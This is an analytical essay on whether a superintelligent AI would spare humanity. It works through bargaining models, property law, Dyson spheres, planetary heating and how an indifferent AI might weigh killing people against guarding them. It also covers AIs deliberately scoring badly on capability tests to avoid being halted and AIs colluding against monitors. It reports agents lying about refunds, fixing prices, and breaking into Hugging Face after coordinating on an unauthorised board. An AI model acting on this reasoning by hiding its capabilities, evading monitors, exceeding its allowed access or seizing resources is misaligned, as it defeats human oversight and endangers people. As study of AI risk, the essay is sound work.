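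The threat of sabotage weakens as the AI grows. Sabotage that destroys 20 units of output is a serious threat to an AI that could produce 100, but only a 2% loss to one that could produce 1,000. Mohseni also points out that the relationship would no longer benefit both sides, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist. It would keep the bargain only to avoid the damage and would have good reason to look for ways to disarm them.

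Apart from this extension, the model makes the strong assumption that if bargaining fails, the AI can take all the resources and lose nothing in the conflict. If people could defend a tenth of the land and energy, a fully independent AI would accept a deal that left them up to a tenth, just as it would if they could destroy a tenth of its output. The pessimistic results therefore apply to an AI that can take almost everything with little loss, as a superintelligence with a large robot workforce probably could.

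### How much would it have to care?

A fully independent AI that gives human welfare zero weight, and that humans can't hurt, loses something on every unit of resources it leaves them. Mohseni calculates how much weight it would need to give their welfare before it left them enough. The weight, α, runs from 0 for an indifferent AI to 1 for one that cares about nothing else. An AI with all the bargaining power keeps humans above their baseline if

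α > κ/(κ + u′)

Here u′ is the rate at which human welfare rises with extra resources when humans have x_h. When s is 10, u′ is about 3.7. The table also gives the minimum weight humans would need under any division of bargaining power.

| AI capability (κ) | Care needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum under any bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
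| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

As the AI becomes more capable, it could do more for its own goal with the resources humans need, so it has to care more about humans before it will leave them alone. The figures in the two columns also get closer, so better bargaining would help humans little.

The individual figures depend on the units used to measure the AI's output. If the units were ten times as large, a capability of 100 would become 10, and the care required would fall from 0.96 to 0.73 even though the AI had not changed. Only the rise towards 1 would occur in any units, and it depends on a premise about the AI's goals.

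### Are the AI's goals insatiable enough?

Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals requires that, as the AI's capability grows, the value to it of one more unit of resources rises without limit relative to that unit's value to humans. This is stronger than the name suggests, because a goal can fail to meet this condition even if more resources would always serve it a little better.

Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips meets the first condition but probably not the second. Each check raises its confidence by less than the one before, so the last tenth of the world's resources would be worth almost nothing to it. Even a very small amount of care for people would lead it to leave them that tenth. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would value the last tenth as much as the first.

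The premise can also fail if human needs shrink fast enough. If AI made resources more productive for humans at the same rate as for itself, the required care would stay at 0.21 however capable the AI became. But at a capability of 100, people would have to live as well as before on a thousandth of the resources. Mohseni accepts that technology reduces the land, food and energy that people need, but only up to a point. This seems right for physical needs, while an open-ended goal has no such limit.

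When Mohseni reran the simulations with goals whose value did not grow with capability, no cases required a weight on humans of 0.9 or more, compared with about 42% when the value did grow. The claim that an AI must care almost exclusively about humans is therefore much less secure than the claim that it must care somewhat. For an indifferent AI, the weaker kind of insatiability is enough to cause trouble, because it has no concern for humans to outweigh even a tiny gain.

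Two further results raise the requirement. An AI might learn to care about a measurable substitute for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are. If the substitute tracked real welfare half as closely as it should, a weight of 0.96 would count as only 0.92. People may also value being able to correct the AI. If the AI expects correction to interfere with its goal, even a modest one, it has to care enough about people to allow it.

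### Would care survive competition?

Some AIs might care about people and others not, and the uncaring ones would have more left to invest. Mohseni models this by letting AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. A caring variant gives humans a share x_a and an uncaring one gives them nothing. Monitors catch an uncaring variant with probability q and confiscate a fraction σ of its resources. Uncaring variants spread if

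σq < x_a

If caring variants give away 10% of their resources and monitors confiscate half of what an uncaring variant has when they catch it, they must catch at least a fifth of the uncaring variants to keep them from gaining an advantage. Using AIs from the same population as monitors creates a tipping point, because uncaring variants don't report one another. If the monitors would catch 30% when almost every AI cared, uncaring variants would die out if they made up less than a third of the population and take over if they made up more.

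AIs that care about humans also have an incentive to let other AIs help them, since each is satisfied when humans are well off, no matter who helped. The AI that cares most gives first, so it grows more slowly than the rest and has less to give later. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little, the human share eventually falls to x_h or below.

But "eventually" could be a very long time. Suppose nobody monitors the AIs, caring variants give away 10%, and uncaring ones start with 1% of AI resources. The whole AI economy would have to grow about a billion billionfold before the uncaring variants held half of those resources. Physical limits might well stop the growth before then. Selection would be a more urgent danger if uncaring variants could steal from caring ones, or if customers and developers preferred them because they did more work for the same money.

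### Will the AI stop needing people?

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI becomes more independent of humans as it becomes more capable. Cotra and Lee's disagreement about robots is partly about how soon this independence will come. Some economists think new tasks for people may keep appearing, in which case AI might never become fully independent.

Humans could benefit from exchange even with an almost independent AI if they needed very little. If AI made resources a thousand times as productive for them, x_h would be 0.001. A 99% independent AI could then leave them far better off than before, as long as they could also keep working with less than 1% of the resources.

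Humans who ask for little also give the AI less reason to replace them. An AI that pays humans half its output has a strong incentive to develop substitutes, while one that pays them 1% can save at most 1% by replacing them. This favours lasting dependence, but only weakly if the AI is patient. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, saving 1% of output every year forever is worth a year's output, which would fund a great deal of research into better robots. A superintelligence will probably stop needing humans eventually, though not necessarily soon.

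### Halting while it is still possible

People who expect the AI to stop needing them might try to halt its development first. Mohseni models this choice with two periods. After the first, humans can either halt development and keep their current deal, or let the AI become more capable and bargain again from a weaker position. They halt if they expect the second deal to be worse.

A halt can be wasteful, because both sides might have preferred to continue on terms that the AI can't credibly promise. In one example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 between the periods. Mohseni varies the AI's later independence and bargaining power and counts the cases in which humans halt wastefully.

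| Weight the AI gives human welfare | Cases with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | None |

A moderately caring AI does worse than an indifferent one because it gives humans such a good deal in the first period that they have more to lose by letting it grow. Only an AI that cares almost entirely about humans can persuade them to let it grow in every case.

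Humans also have to recognise when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI that they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI has a reason to do badly on their tests. For example, if being allowed to continue is worth 100 to an AI and the tests expose 30% of attempts to hide ability, it will hide its ability as long as what it gives up to do so is worth less than 70 to it. A caring AI would do the same, so a deliberately poor score would not show that the AI was hostile. Mohseni proves this when highly capable AIs are not too common. If they were common, humans could no longer assume that a low score meant a weak AI.

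A device that bound the AI to future terms would make wasteful halts unnecessary, but it would have to keep working even if the AI could later outthink whoever enforced it. Humans would also have to negotiate its terms, and could ask for far more before a takeoff than after one. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while people can still halt the transition. In a hard takeoff, people would lose that ability within a few months of the first clear sign of danger, so they would have to do most of the work before anyone knew it was necessary.

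## Would property law protect humans, and would rival AIs help?

Property law might bind AIs to future terms. In a world with many AIs, each would need some way to stop the others from taking its chips and power stations. If property law provided that protection and also covered people's homes and savings, an AI that needed nothing from humans might still have a reason to leave their property alone.

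### A country to retire in

Hanson made this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after a workshop where most of the experts agreed that future robots must have the right values. He compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. Emigrants look for a place where they can sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and live without much fear of robbery or murder. They pay little attention to how the inhabitants answer surveys about values.

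Hanson expects people to have useful skills to sell until robots become vastly more capable. After that, people would be like pensioners who have little to sell and depend on the inhabitants of wherever they choose to retire to respect their savings. Hanson thinks they could prosper for a long time if robots used "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they used with humans. The economy would be so large that even a modest income would buy a comfortable life.

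A reader objected that engineers who could build robots to obey the law could presumably give them other good values too. But the argument is most useful for AIs whose values nobody got right, which would keep the law only because they needed it themselves. Pensioners also have protections that humans would lack among AIs, since pensioners can vote and their neighbours have parents and expect to grow old. With an indifferent superintelligence, humans' protection would depend on whether the law AIs kept among themselves was the same law that protected humans.

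### Barnett's peaceful obsolescence

Barnett, who expects wages to eventually fall below subsistence, has argued for a similar future in online essays and discussions. He thinks human labour will become obsolete without a war. An AI that wants paperclips could take a job and buy them with its wages. A more capable AI would earn more, so it could get rich without a coup. Humans would start out owning most of the capital and could live on it as retired people do, with help from welfare.

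Barnett also argues that both sides usually lose less by compromising than by fighting. A coup can fail, and the plotters may give themselves away while recruiting allies. Even a successful coup destroys things the winners wanted. *Consider granting AIs freedom* similarly argues that legal rights would give AIs a reason not to steal or rebel, as in Salib and Goldstein's game.

In an exchange with a critic, Barnett reportedly put the probability that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, assuming transformative AI arrives this century. He also considered it "highly likely" that humans would at some point trade with AIs that don't share their exact values. The 5% averages over many kinds of AI and many speeds of transition, so it doesn't estimate what an indifferent superintelligence in particular would do. It also covers only extinction, and people could lose their property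 and survive.

High wages don't remove the incentive to steal. An AI with an insatiable goal could earn its wages and also want what humans own, so only the risk of taking it and the losses involved would restrain the AI. Both would be high for an AI that was one of many in a slow transition, but they might be very low after a hard takeoff. A deal would still be better for both sides than a war, as in Fearon's model, but it could leave humans with very little.

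### What owners would earn if the law held

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel work out what would happen to owners after full automation. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think this was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as people accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. In developed countries, owners of capital have received only about 20 to 40% of income.

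Robots that can use the hammers themselves would remove this limit. Returns could then stay high however much capital people accumulated, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100%. Someone with a large portfolio of shares could become extremely rich without working.

Many people own little that would gain value if the world filled up with solar panels and robot factories. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and the poorer half hold about 1% of the stock owned by households. People with modest wealth typically have much of it in a house, which contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. That pasture might become very valuable in such a world, but the house probably wouldn't.

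Trammell and Patel predict that nearly everything will eventually belong to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of investment risk and can commit to continuing this way. They are describing people and family trusts, and they treat AIs as capital that people own. In Hanson's and Barnett's futures, AIs would own property too. An AI with an insatiable goal would be an ideal saver, since it would spend only on what helped it acquire more. It would lack only starting wealth, which it could earn.

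As an invented example, suppose humans own 99% of all wealth and AIs own 1%. The AIs reinvest everything and double their wealth each year. Human wealth grows by 50% a year, because people spend some of it and earn lower returns on the rest. The supply of land is fixed, and its price rises in line with total wealth.

| Year | Human wealth (start = 1) | Human share of all wealth | Land that human wealth could buy (start = 100) |
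|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 58 | 85% | 86 |
| 20 | 3,300 | 24% | 24 |
| 30 | 190,000 | 1.7% | 1.8 |

After 30 years, people could buy 190,000 times as many manufactured goods if the prices of those goods had not changed, but only about a fifty-seventh as much land. A family that began by spending 1% of its wealth on the land that fed it would now need to spend 57%, and one that began at 2% could no longer afford that land. As Smith warned, energy could become unaffordable in the same way. Better farming would help, and so would already owning the land, as long as the owner could pay the taxes on it.

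Land might not become this expensive for a long time. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, with few signs that this share is rising. But they expect it to approach 100% if technology nears its limits and factories fill the world. The ratio of rents to total income would then be about 20 times what it is now.

The human share of wealth would hardly fall if people could make the same investments as AIs. With the same returns, people who spent 1% of their wealth each year would still own more than 98% of everything after 30 years. Trammell and Patel doubt that small investors will earn the same returns as large ones, partly because the fastest-growing companies may stay private. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

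*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues, more pessimistically, that rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and people can't buy a share of all of it because they don't know which kinds will matter. AIs would know more about this than humans, so the human share could shrink without any AI breaking the law. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, therefore expects it to fall to roughly zero.

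### What the growth models leave out

In a standard growth model, next year's wealth is this year's wealth plus returns and minus spending. Because the model has no term for theft, it can be used to estimate how much secure property would be worth, but not whether property would be secure. If there were a 10% chance each year that AIs would seize everything humans owned, humans would have only about a 4% chance of still owning anything after 30 years, however fast their wealth grew.

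Several critics of Trammell and Patel have raised this or a similar point. Ben Thompson, of the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to assume both that AI is dominant and that property law stays stable, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that key assumptions in such debates are often unstated and sometimes absurd. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) instead addresses claims that arise within the model, namely whether labour's share of income will go to zero and whether a global tax on capital would then be the only way to limit inequality.

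Trammell and Patel suggest that people who have no economic power and aren't needed for production may still keep political power if they can cause enough destruction, for example with biological weapons. The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replies that such weapons mostly endanger humans and do little harm to a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, it would also give that state a reason to want fewer humans at large. This reply is strong when the other side is an AI, because an AI can't catch a disease.

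Thompson overstates the problem, though. Property law could remain stable under a dominant group of AIs if they wanted it for themselves, but they might not let it cover humans.

### A law for AIs only

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on *If Anyone Builds It*, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that neither property law nor rival AIs would protect humans. In its example, two AIs agree to respect each other's property but see no need to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Neither would consider the other a thief for taking human property, just as people don't suspect a farmer of being a thief because he takes his hens' eggs.

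Human legal systems have protected property rights within one group while denying them to another. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts between slaveholders while the law treated enslaved people as property. This did not make the slaveholders' own property rights collapse. Buyers and sellers of cotton still trusted one another enough to trade, and slavery there ended only after the war.

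Guive Assadi, who works with Barnett at Mechanize, thinks such an exclusion would be dangerous for the AIs themselves. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. He argues that the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next. People would then invest and work less, and there would be less to buy.

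His main historical example is Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. In AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. There was also a civil war, so confiscation was not the only cause. The Bolsheviks also took from people whose work the economy needed, whereas humans living on their savings would be more like landlords. After the Second World War, Japan's government made landlords sell most of their rented farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and the economy grew quickly for decades.

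A simple calculation shows how much fear it would take to deter an AI. Let h be the share of all property that humans own. If AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has, every AI's holdings grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Now suppose the seizure adds a probability p that an AI later loses everything in the same way. On average, the AI gains if

(1 − p)/(1 − h) > 1, which means p < h

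This assumes the seizure uses no resources and destroys nothing, and that the AI values its last tonne of zinc as much as its first. If humans own 85% of everything, as they do after ten years in the table above, an AI would accept any risk below 85%. After 30 years, when they own 1.7%, a 2% risk would deter it.

Humans would therefore be safer, at least from seizure, once they owned only a small share of all property. In a slow transition, their share might shrink peacefully. In a hard takeoff, an AI could seize property while humans still owned nearly all of it.

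### Who would be next?

Even a 2% risk might not exist if the AIs could exclude humans and be sure that no AIs would be excluded later. Assadi thinks they couldn't be sure, because AIs become obsolete too. Suppose humans do no useful work, older AIs do some, and the newest AIs do most of it. If the AIs decide that owners who do nothing useful can lose their property, the older AIs will be in danger as soon as a better model takes their jobs. The older AIs therefore have a reason to defend the humans' rights.

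The newest AIs would still depend on weaker ones, even if they felt safe. In the interview, Filan imagines that the newest AIs do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do 40%. Assadi replies that if the newest AIs expropriated humans, the weaker ones might strike or ask for higher wages. Filan points out that the newest AIs could then seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first. He adds that an economy would probably always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, so the newest AIs would have to rebuild much of what they had replaced.

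All this makes exclusion riskier for AIs than the comparison with hens implies. But the older AIs are in danger only if the rule is that useless owners lose their property. A rule that only AIs can own property would protect an obsolete AI as well as a new one, just as white Southerners could grow old and stop working without fearing that anyone would enslave them.

Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans, since they might instead form rival coalitions that include humans. That is plausible if humans and AIs have run companies together for decades. He also thinks AIs would be more likely to unite against humans if the law denied AIs rights, citing slave revolts that led to massacres of free people.

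His argument also requires an older AI to mind being replaced. People mind losing their savings because they want to spend them. An AI that only wants more paperclips to exist would lose nothing if its property went to a newer AI with the same goal, so it could plan its own replacement without wanting any protection for retired AIs. It would only fear having its property taken by AIs with different goals. Filan also suggests that AIs may be easier to upgrade than human brains, in which case they might never have to retire.

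AIs might also know more about one another's intentions than humans do. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a new AI that both trust to carry out an agreement. Humans couldn't join such a deal, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a dishonest one. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in the jointly built AI. This is true of today's systems, but a superintelligence might redesign itself to be easier to inspect, and would have a strong incentive to if other AIs would then trust it.

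AIs could also take a great deal from humans without breaking any precedent. Trammell and Patel repeat the standard point that a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land. If AIs controlled the government and humans owned most of the land, the AIs could tax away nearly all the rent without expecting production to fall. An owner whose farm produced only enough for her own family would have to sell it to pay the tax. Because the law would apply equally to everyone, AIs would have little reason to fear that their own property would be taken next.

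### An AI that fears its own creations

An AI might also leave human property alone because it couldn't become strong enough to take it without creating something that would rob the AI too. The economist Gans (2017) develops this idea in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, using a model of a "jungle" in which stronger agents take whatever they want from weaker ones.

People in the model have strengths from 0 to 1. The AI starts at strength 0 and can spend c(s) to reach strength s, after which it takes everything held by people weaker than s. It keeps getting stronger as long as it can take more from the next person than it spends on the extra strength.

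For example, suppose people hold 100 units, spread evenly across all strengths. If c(s) is 40s², every increase in strength gains the AI more than it spends, so it spends 40 units and takes all 100. If c(s) is 80s², it stops at a strength of 0.625, having spent about 31 units to take 62.5, and the strongest 37.5% of people keep their property.

Gans then assumes instead that an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power takes an AI specialised in gaining power. A paperclip AI would face the same problem with this specialist that humans face with the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger and have a different goal, so it would leave nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on. It can still use AIs that do research, because they can't take its resources. Everything it gets from humans comes through voluntary trade,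 so Gans concludes that its existence can't make them worse off.

The paperclip AI might try giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist, like Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, could never be certain it had enough power. It would keep using resources to get more.

Gans acknowledges that the result fails if one AI can improve itself and keep its original goal. An AI could also run more copies of itself, which would presumably share its goal. Gans also treats betrayal as certain in the proof. Suppose the AI can get 10 units by trading, while a loyal specialist would bring it 100 and a disloyal one would leave it nothing. The AI gains on average by switching the specialist on if the chance of loyalty is better than 10%. A superintelligence would probably be much better than people at building AIs that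 share its goals, so such restraint is more likely early in a takeoff, when an AI still has trouble predicting what its successors will do. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans warns that the greater risk is that someone builds an AI to acquire power and succeeds.

### One AI or several

If a single AI outgrew all the others, it would no longer need property law to keep the peace with them. Assadi accepts that his argument would then fail, because the AI could take everything without alarming anyone whose cooperation it needed. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion through software alone at 5 to 10%, mainly because the supply of chips would be fixed and AIs would have to generate all their own training data. He published this estimate before METR measured the faster pace of research at Anthropic. Those measurements make such a low figure harder to defend, though they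 don't show that an explosion is coming.

Several rival AIs would at least need some rules, and people might be able to flee from one AI to another. The rivals might agree to leave human property alone to avoid fighting over it, but they could also agree to divide it among themselves. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals in the late eighteenth century, yet they divided Poland in three rounds until nothing was left. Suppose three AIs own 100 units each and humans own 30. If one AI took all 30, the other two would have reason to object, but if each took 10, none would gain an advantage over the others.

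AIs with the same goals count as one party, so a billion copies of three models might amount to only three parties. Three parties would find it much easier to reach an agreement than a billion would. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that rivals might merge, or build a single successor to represent all their goals.

Human property would be safest if there were many AIs of similar strength that could not read one another's intentions and had invested in the same companies as humans. Seizing a pension fund's shares would then harm any AI that had lent the fund money. Assadi expects a slow transition to create ties like these. He thinks AIs would be most likely to expropriate humans if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly encountered human society. He compares this to the British colonisation of Tasmania, which he considers the clearest case in which total expropriation served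 the conquerors' interests. A hard takeoff would be much closer to such a sudden encounter than to a gradual merger of two economies.

### How present agents treat property

AI agents that handle money provide some early evidence of how AIs behave in trade. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The model found suppliers, set prices and served customers, but it lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. Its failures were due more to incompetence than to dishonesty. Andon Labs, which ran the experiment with Anthropic, has since reported that stronger models make much more money in simulated businesses, sometimes by lying about refunds or fixing prices with competitors.

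A more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. They seemed mainly to want to know how the test's scorer worked. The incident shows that AIs can cooperate against an outsider's property without being told to. It is very weak evidence of how a superintelligence would act in a society with property law, because these agents owned nothing, had no future business with Hugging Face, and had no reason to fear that other agents would rob them next.

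## Would it simply leave humans alone?

An AI that needed nothing from people and had no rivals to fear might still spare them if taking the Earth was not worth the trouble. Space holds far more energy and material than the Earth does. Some supporters of rapid AI development therefore expect a superintelligence to move into the solar system and leave the Earth as it is.

Yudkowsky compared the Earth's sunlight to Bernard Arnault's $77 in reply to this claim, and the sum comes from geometry. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius R of about 6.4 million metres, at a distance d of 150 billion metres. The Sun's light spreads evenly over a sphere of radius d, so the share that hits the Earth is

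πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about one part in 2.2 billion, and the same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77.

Suppose an AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures all the Sun's light. If it leaves a gap so that the Earth still gets daylight, it permanently loses a tiny share of that energy. An indifferent AI gets nothing in return, so it fills the gap as long as the extra collectors produce more energy than it takes to build them. This is a good argument against the idea that the size of the solar system protects people, but it leaves open how soon an AI would build such a sphere and whether its goal would call for one.

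Yudkowsky adds that people could live on much less than all the Earth's sunlight. Eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, use 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Growing their food would take far more sunlight, because crops turn only a small part of it into calories. Still, an AI that wanted to keep people alive could probably do so even with only the Earth's resources.

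### When the Earth would fill up

People would run into trouble long before an AI finished a Dyson sphere. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, and the Earth receives about 8,500 times as much from the Sun, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. An industry that started at today's level of energy use would match the Earth's sunlight after 13 doublings and the whole output of the Sun after another 31. At one doubling a year, it would reach the first level in 13 years and the second in 44. At one doubling a month, it would reach them in 13 months and in less than four years.

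By Binder's estimates, one doubling a year is roughly plausible for robots using today's technology. Monthly doublings would require something like the tiny self-copying machines in Forethought's third stage. An AI might also start with a much smaller industry than humanity's. If it started with a thousandth as much energy, it would need ten more doublings.

At thirteen doublings, the AI would also need all the sunlight reaching Earth, including what falls on the oceans and what the clouds reflect. If real solar panels produce 36 watts per square metre on average, about 20% of the sunlight reaching the ground, they would cover nearly all the world's land after only eight doublings.

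The AI could save land by using nuclear power, or by collecting sunlight in space and beaming the energy down. But almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and energy from these sources would add to the heat the Earth already gets from the Sun. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space, as an object at 255 kelvin would. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so P watts of extra heat would raise that temperature to

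T = 255 × (1 + P / (1.2 × 10¹⁷))^¼

The table compares using only solar panels on the ground with using only energy that adds heat.

| Doublings from today | Energy use (watts) | Land under panels, if all the energy is solar | Warming, if none of it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 24% | 0.7 °C |
| 8 | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 95% | 2.7 °C |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | More than exists | 10 °C |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | More than exists | About 60 °C |

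The warming figures assume that the heat spreads evenly, the atmosphere stays the same and the planet has time to reach its new temperature. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so the real warming would probably be greater. It would also come later, because the oceans warm slowly. At the tenth doubling, the extra heat would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by roughly 4 °C a year. An industry that doubled every month would therefore grow far beyond the tenth doubling before most of the warming happened.

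An AI would have its own reasons to limit the heat, since chips need cooling. But machines can work at temperatures that would kill crops, so it might not act until long after people needed it to. It could also pollute the air in ways that harmed people but not its machines.

### Would it go to space first?

A solar panel in orbit receives seven or eight times as much sunlight as one on the ground, because night and clouds don't interrupt it. Asteroids contain metal, and nobody lives on them. An AI that already had factories in space might find the Earth a poor place to build.

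But the AI would start on Earth, where the mines, power stations and chip factories are. Suppose it can launch a thousandth of its industry into space, and that industry doubles every six months in space and every year on Earth. After ten years, the space industry is as large as the industry on Earth. By then the industry on Earth has doubled ten times. If it started at today's energy use and ran on nuclear power, that would be enough to warm the planet by about 10 °C.

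The AI could avoid this by sending all its new robots into space. It would do that as long as each new robot produced more there than on Earth, which might give people some extra years. But as the best sites in space filled up, a new robot would eventually produce more on Earth.

Soares, who worked with Benson-Tilsen on the proof about resource-seeking, similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the Earth's living things, because it can use both. It would gain energy from burning forests and animals as long as they yielded more than it took to collect them. Soares recalls that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. If it held everywhere, burning every living thing would yield about ten days' worth of sunlight,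 once. That is a very small gain, and an AI short of robots would have better uses for them. The AI's factories would be a much greater danger to people than its demand for fuel.

### An AI that wants little

The best reason to expect an AI to ignore people is that its goal might need few resources. If a few gigawatts were enough, the AI could leave almost everything to humanity and do little damage.

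Yudkowsky replies that companies would keep building after making such an AI. If OpenAI built one that went off into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, its competitors would continue. One ambitious superintelligence among many would be enough to use up the sunlight.

This argument is strong as long as the industry keeps producing AIs, but it would not apply if the first superintelligence had a modest goal and stopped anyone from building another. That AI would still have to supervise every large computer in the world, so it could not simply ignore people.

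Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI on hard problems makes it persistent. He compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that has no feelings about pawns but fights for every one because that is how it wins. A programmer would have to deliberately make it give pawns away once a win was certain. The comparison is less convincing as evidence that an AI would have an insatiable goal, because Stockfish stops when the game ends. An AI could likewise be relentless at each task without wanting all of the Sun's energy.

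His more technical argument is that training might give an AI a messy goal with many parts, and that the AI would want more energy if even one part were open-ended. Suppose each part has a 5% chance of being open-ended, independently of the others. The chance that none of them is open-ended is then about 60% with ten parts and 0.6% with a hundred. Nobody knows how many parts such a goal would have or how likely each is to be open-ended, so the argument casts doubt on an AI having modest goals but doesn't rule it out.

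An AI that only wants its goal met well enough might also build a successor that pursues the same goal without limit, because the successor would meet it well enough too. The AI would avoid this only if it also cared about how much its successor did.

### Removing people or guarding them

An AI that attacked people to take over the Earth might fail or damage things it wanted. But Soares thinks leaving people alone would be risky too, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the new one might be a serious rival. He argues that killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to prevent this, since clever people would try to evade surveillance.

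A reader replied that several superintelligent guards for each person would need little energy compared with keeping the person alive. Paul Christiano, who researches how to align AI with human aims, argued in the discussion of Soares's post that a powerful AI could reduce the danger from humans to almost nothing with less than a trillionth of its resources.

Guarding people would probably take few resources, but an indifferent AI would still choose whichever option took fewer. Suppose guarding humanity takes 1 unit of resources a year and killing everyone takes 6 units once. To an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, guarding people forever is equivalent to using 10 units now, so it would kill them. If killing everyone took 15 units because people could retaliate with nuclear weapons, it would guard them instead.

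The AI could also remove the danger by destroying the world's chip factories instead of wiping out humanity. There are fairly few, and Lee thinks replacing their workers' knowledge alone might take decades. People might then survive with hardly any new computers. An AI that wanted no land or energy from them could find this easier than killing them or constantly guarding them.

Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would fight back if the AI's industry ruined their climate, and he expects a takeover to end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction. Resistance could deter an AI that was still weak, but if it failed, it would give the AI a reason to kill people it might otherwise have ignored.

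### Paying it to limit the damage

Thompson suggests that people could pay the AI to do less damage instead of fighting it. A patient AI that taxed people might limit the damage without such a payment, since ruining their farms would reduce what it could collect.

A self-sufficient AI has no such reason to hold back. Suppose heat from its factories does people 40 units of harm a year, and the AI could avoid the harm by spending 10 units a year to run its hottest factories in orbit. If people paid the AI between 10 and 40 units a year to do this, both sides would be better off. The AI could measure its own heat very accurately, but people would need a way to check its measurements.

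Greater harm would make people willing to offer the AI more to prevent it, but it wouldn't increase what they can offer. Suppose preventing the damage takes 1% of the AI's output and people can offer 10 units a year in return. They can fully compensate the AI until it produces more than 1,000 units a year. If it produces 100 units a year now and its output doubles every year, it will pass that limit in a little over three years.

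People would also have trouble finding something to offer in return, since a self-sufficient AI needs nothing they make. They could offer land, or metal that it would otherwise have to dig up elsewhere. But if the AI could seize the land for 4 units, it wouldn't use more than 4 units to prevent damage in exchange for it. And once it knew that people would give things up to prevent damage, it could threaten to build factories it didn't want.

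In an ordinary Coasean bargain, a court decides whether a factory has a right to pollute or its neighbours have a right to clean air. With no court above the AI, people would have to pay it for a climate they used to have for free. The proposal is most promising early in a takeoff, when the AI still wants human help and its industry is small enough for people to afford the payments.

### Would a little care be enough?

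An AI with a very slight preference for keeping people alive might behave very differently from an indifferent one. Christiano accepts that an AI with no such preference could kill everyone for their resources, but thinks other causes of death are more likely. He guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting species, honouring gods and many other things. An AI that people created through a messy training process might easily care that much about them.

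Most of an AI's loss from sparing people would come from delay. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that for each year an AI postpones its expansion into space, about three more galaxies pass permanently out of reach as the universe expands. Those galaxies are about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, but they contain hundreds of billions of stars. The loss from leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere around one star is negligible by comparison. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year.

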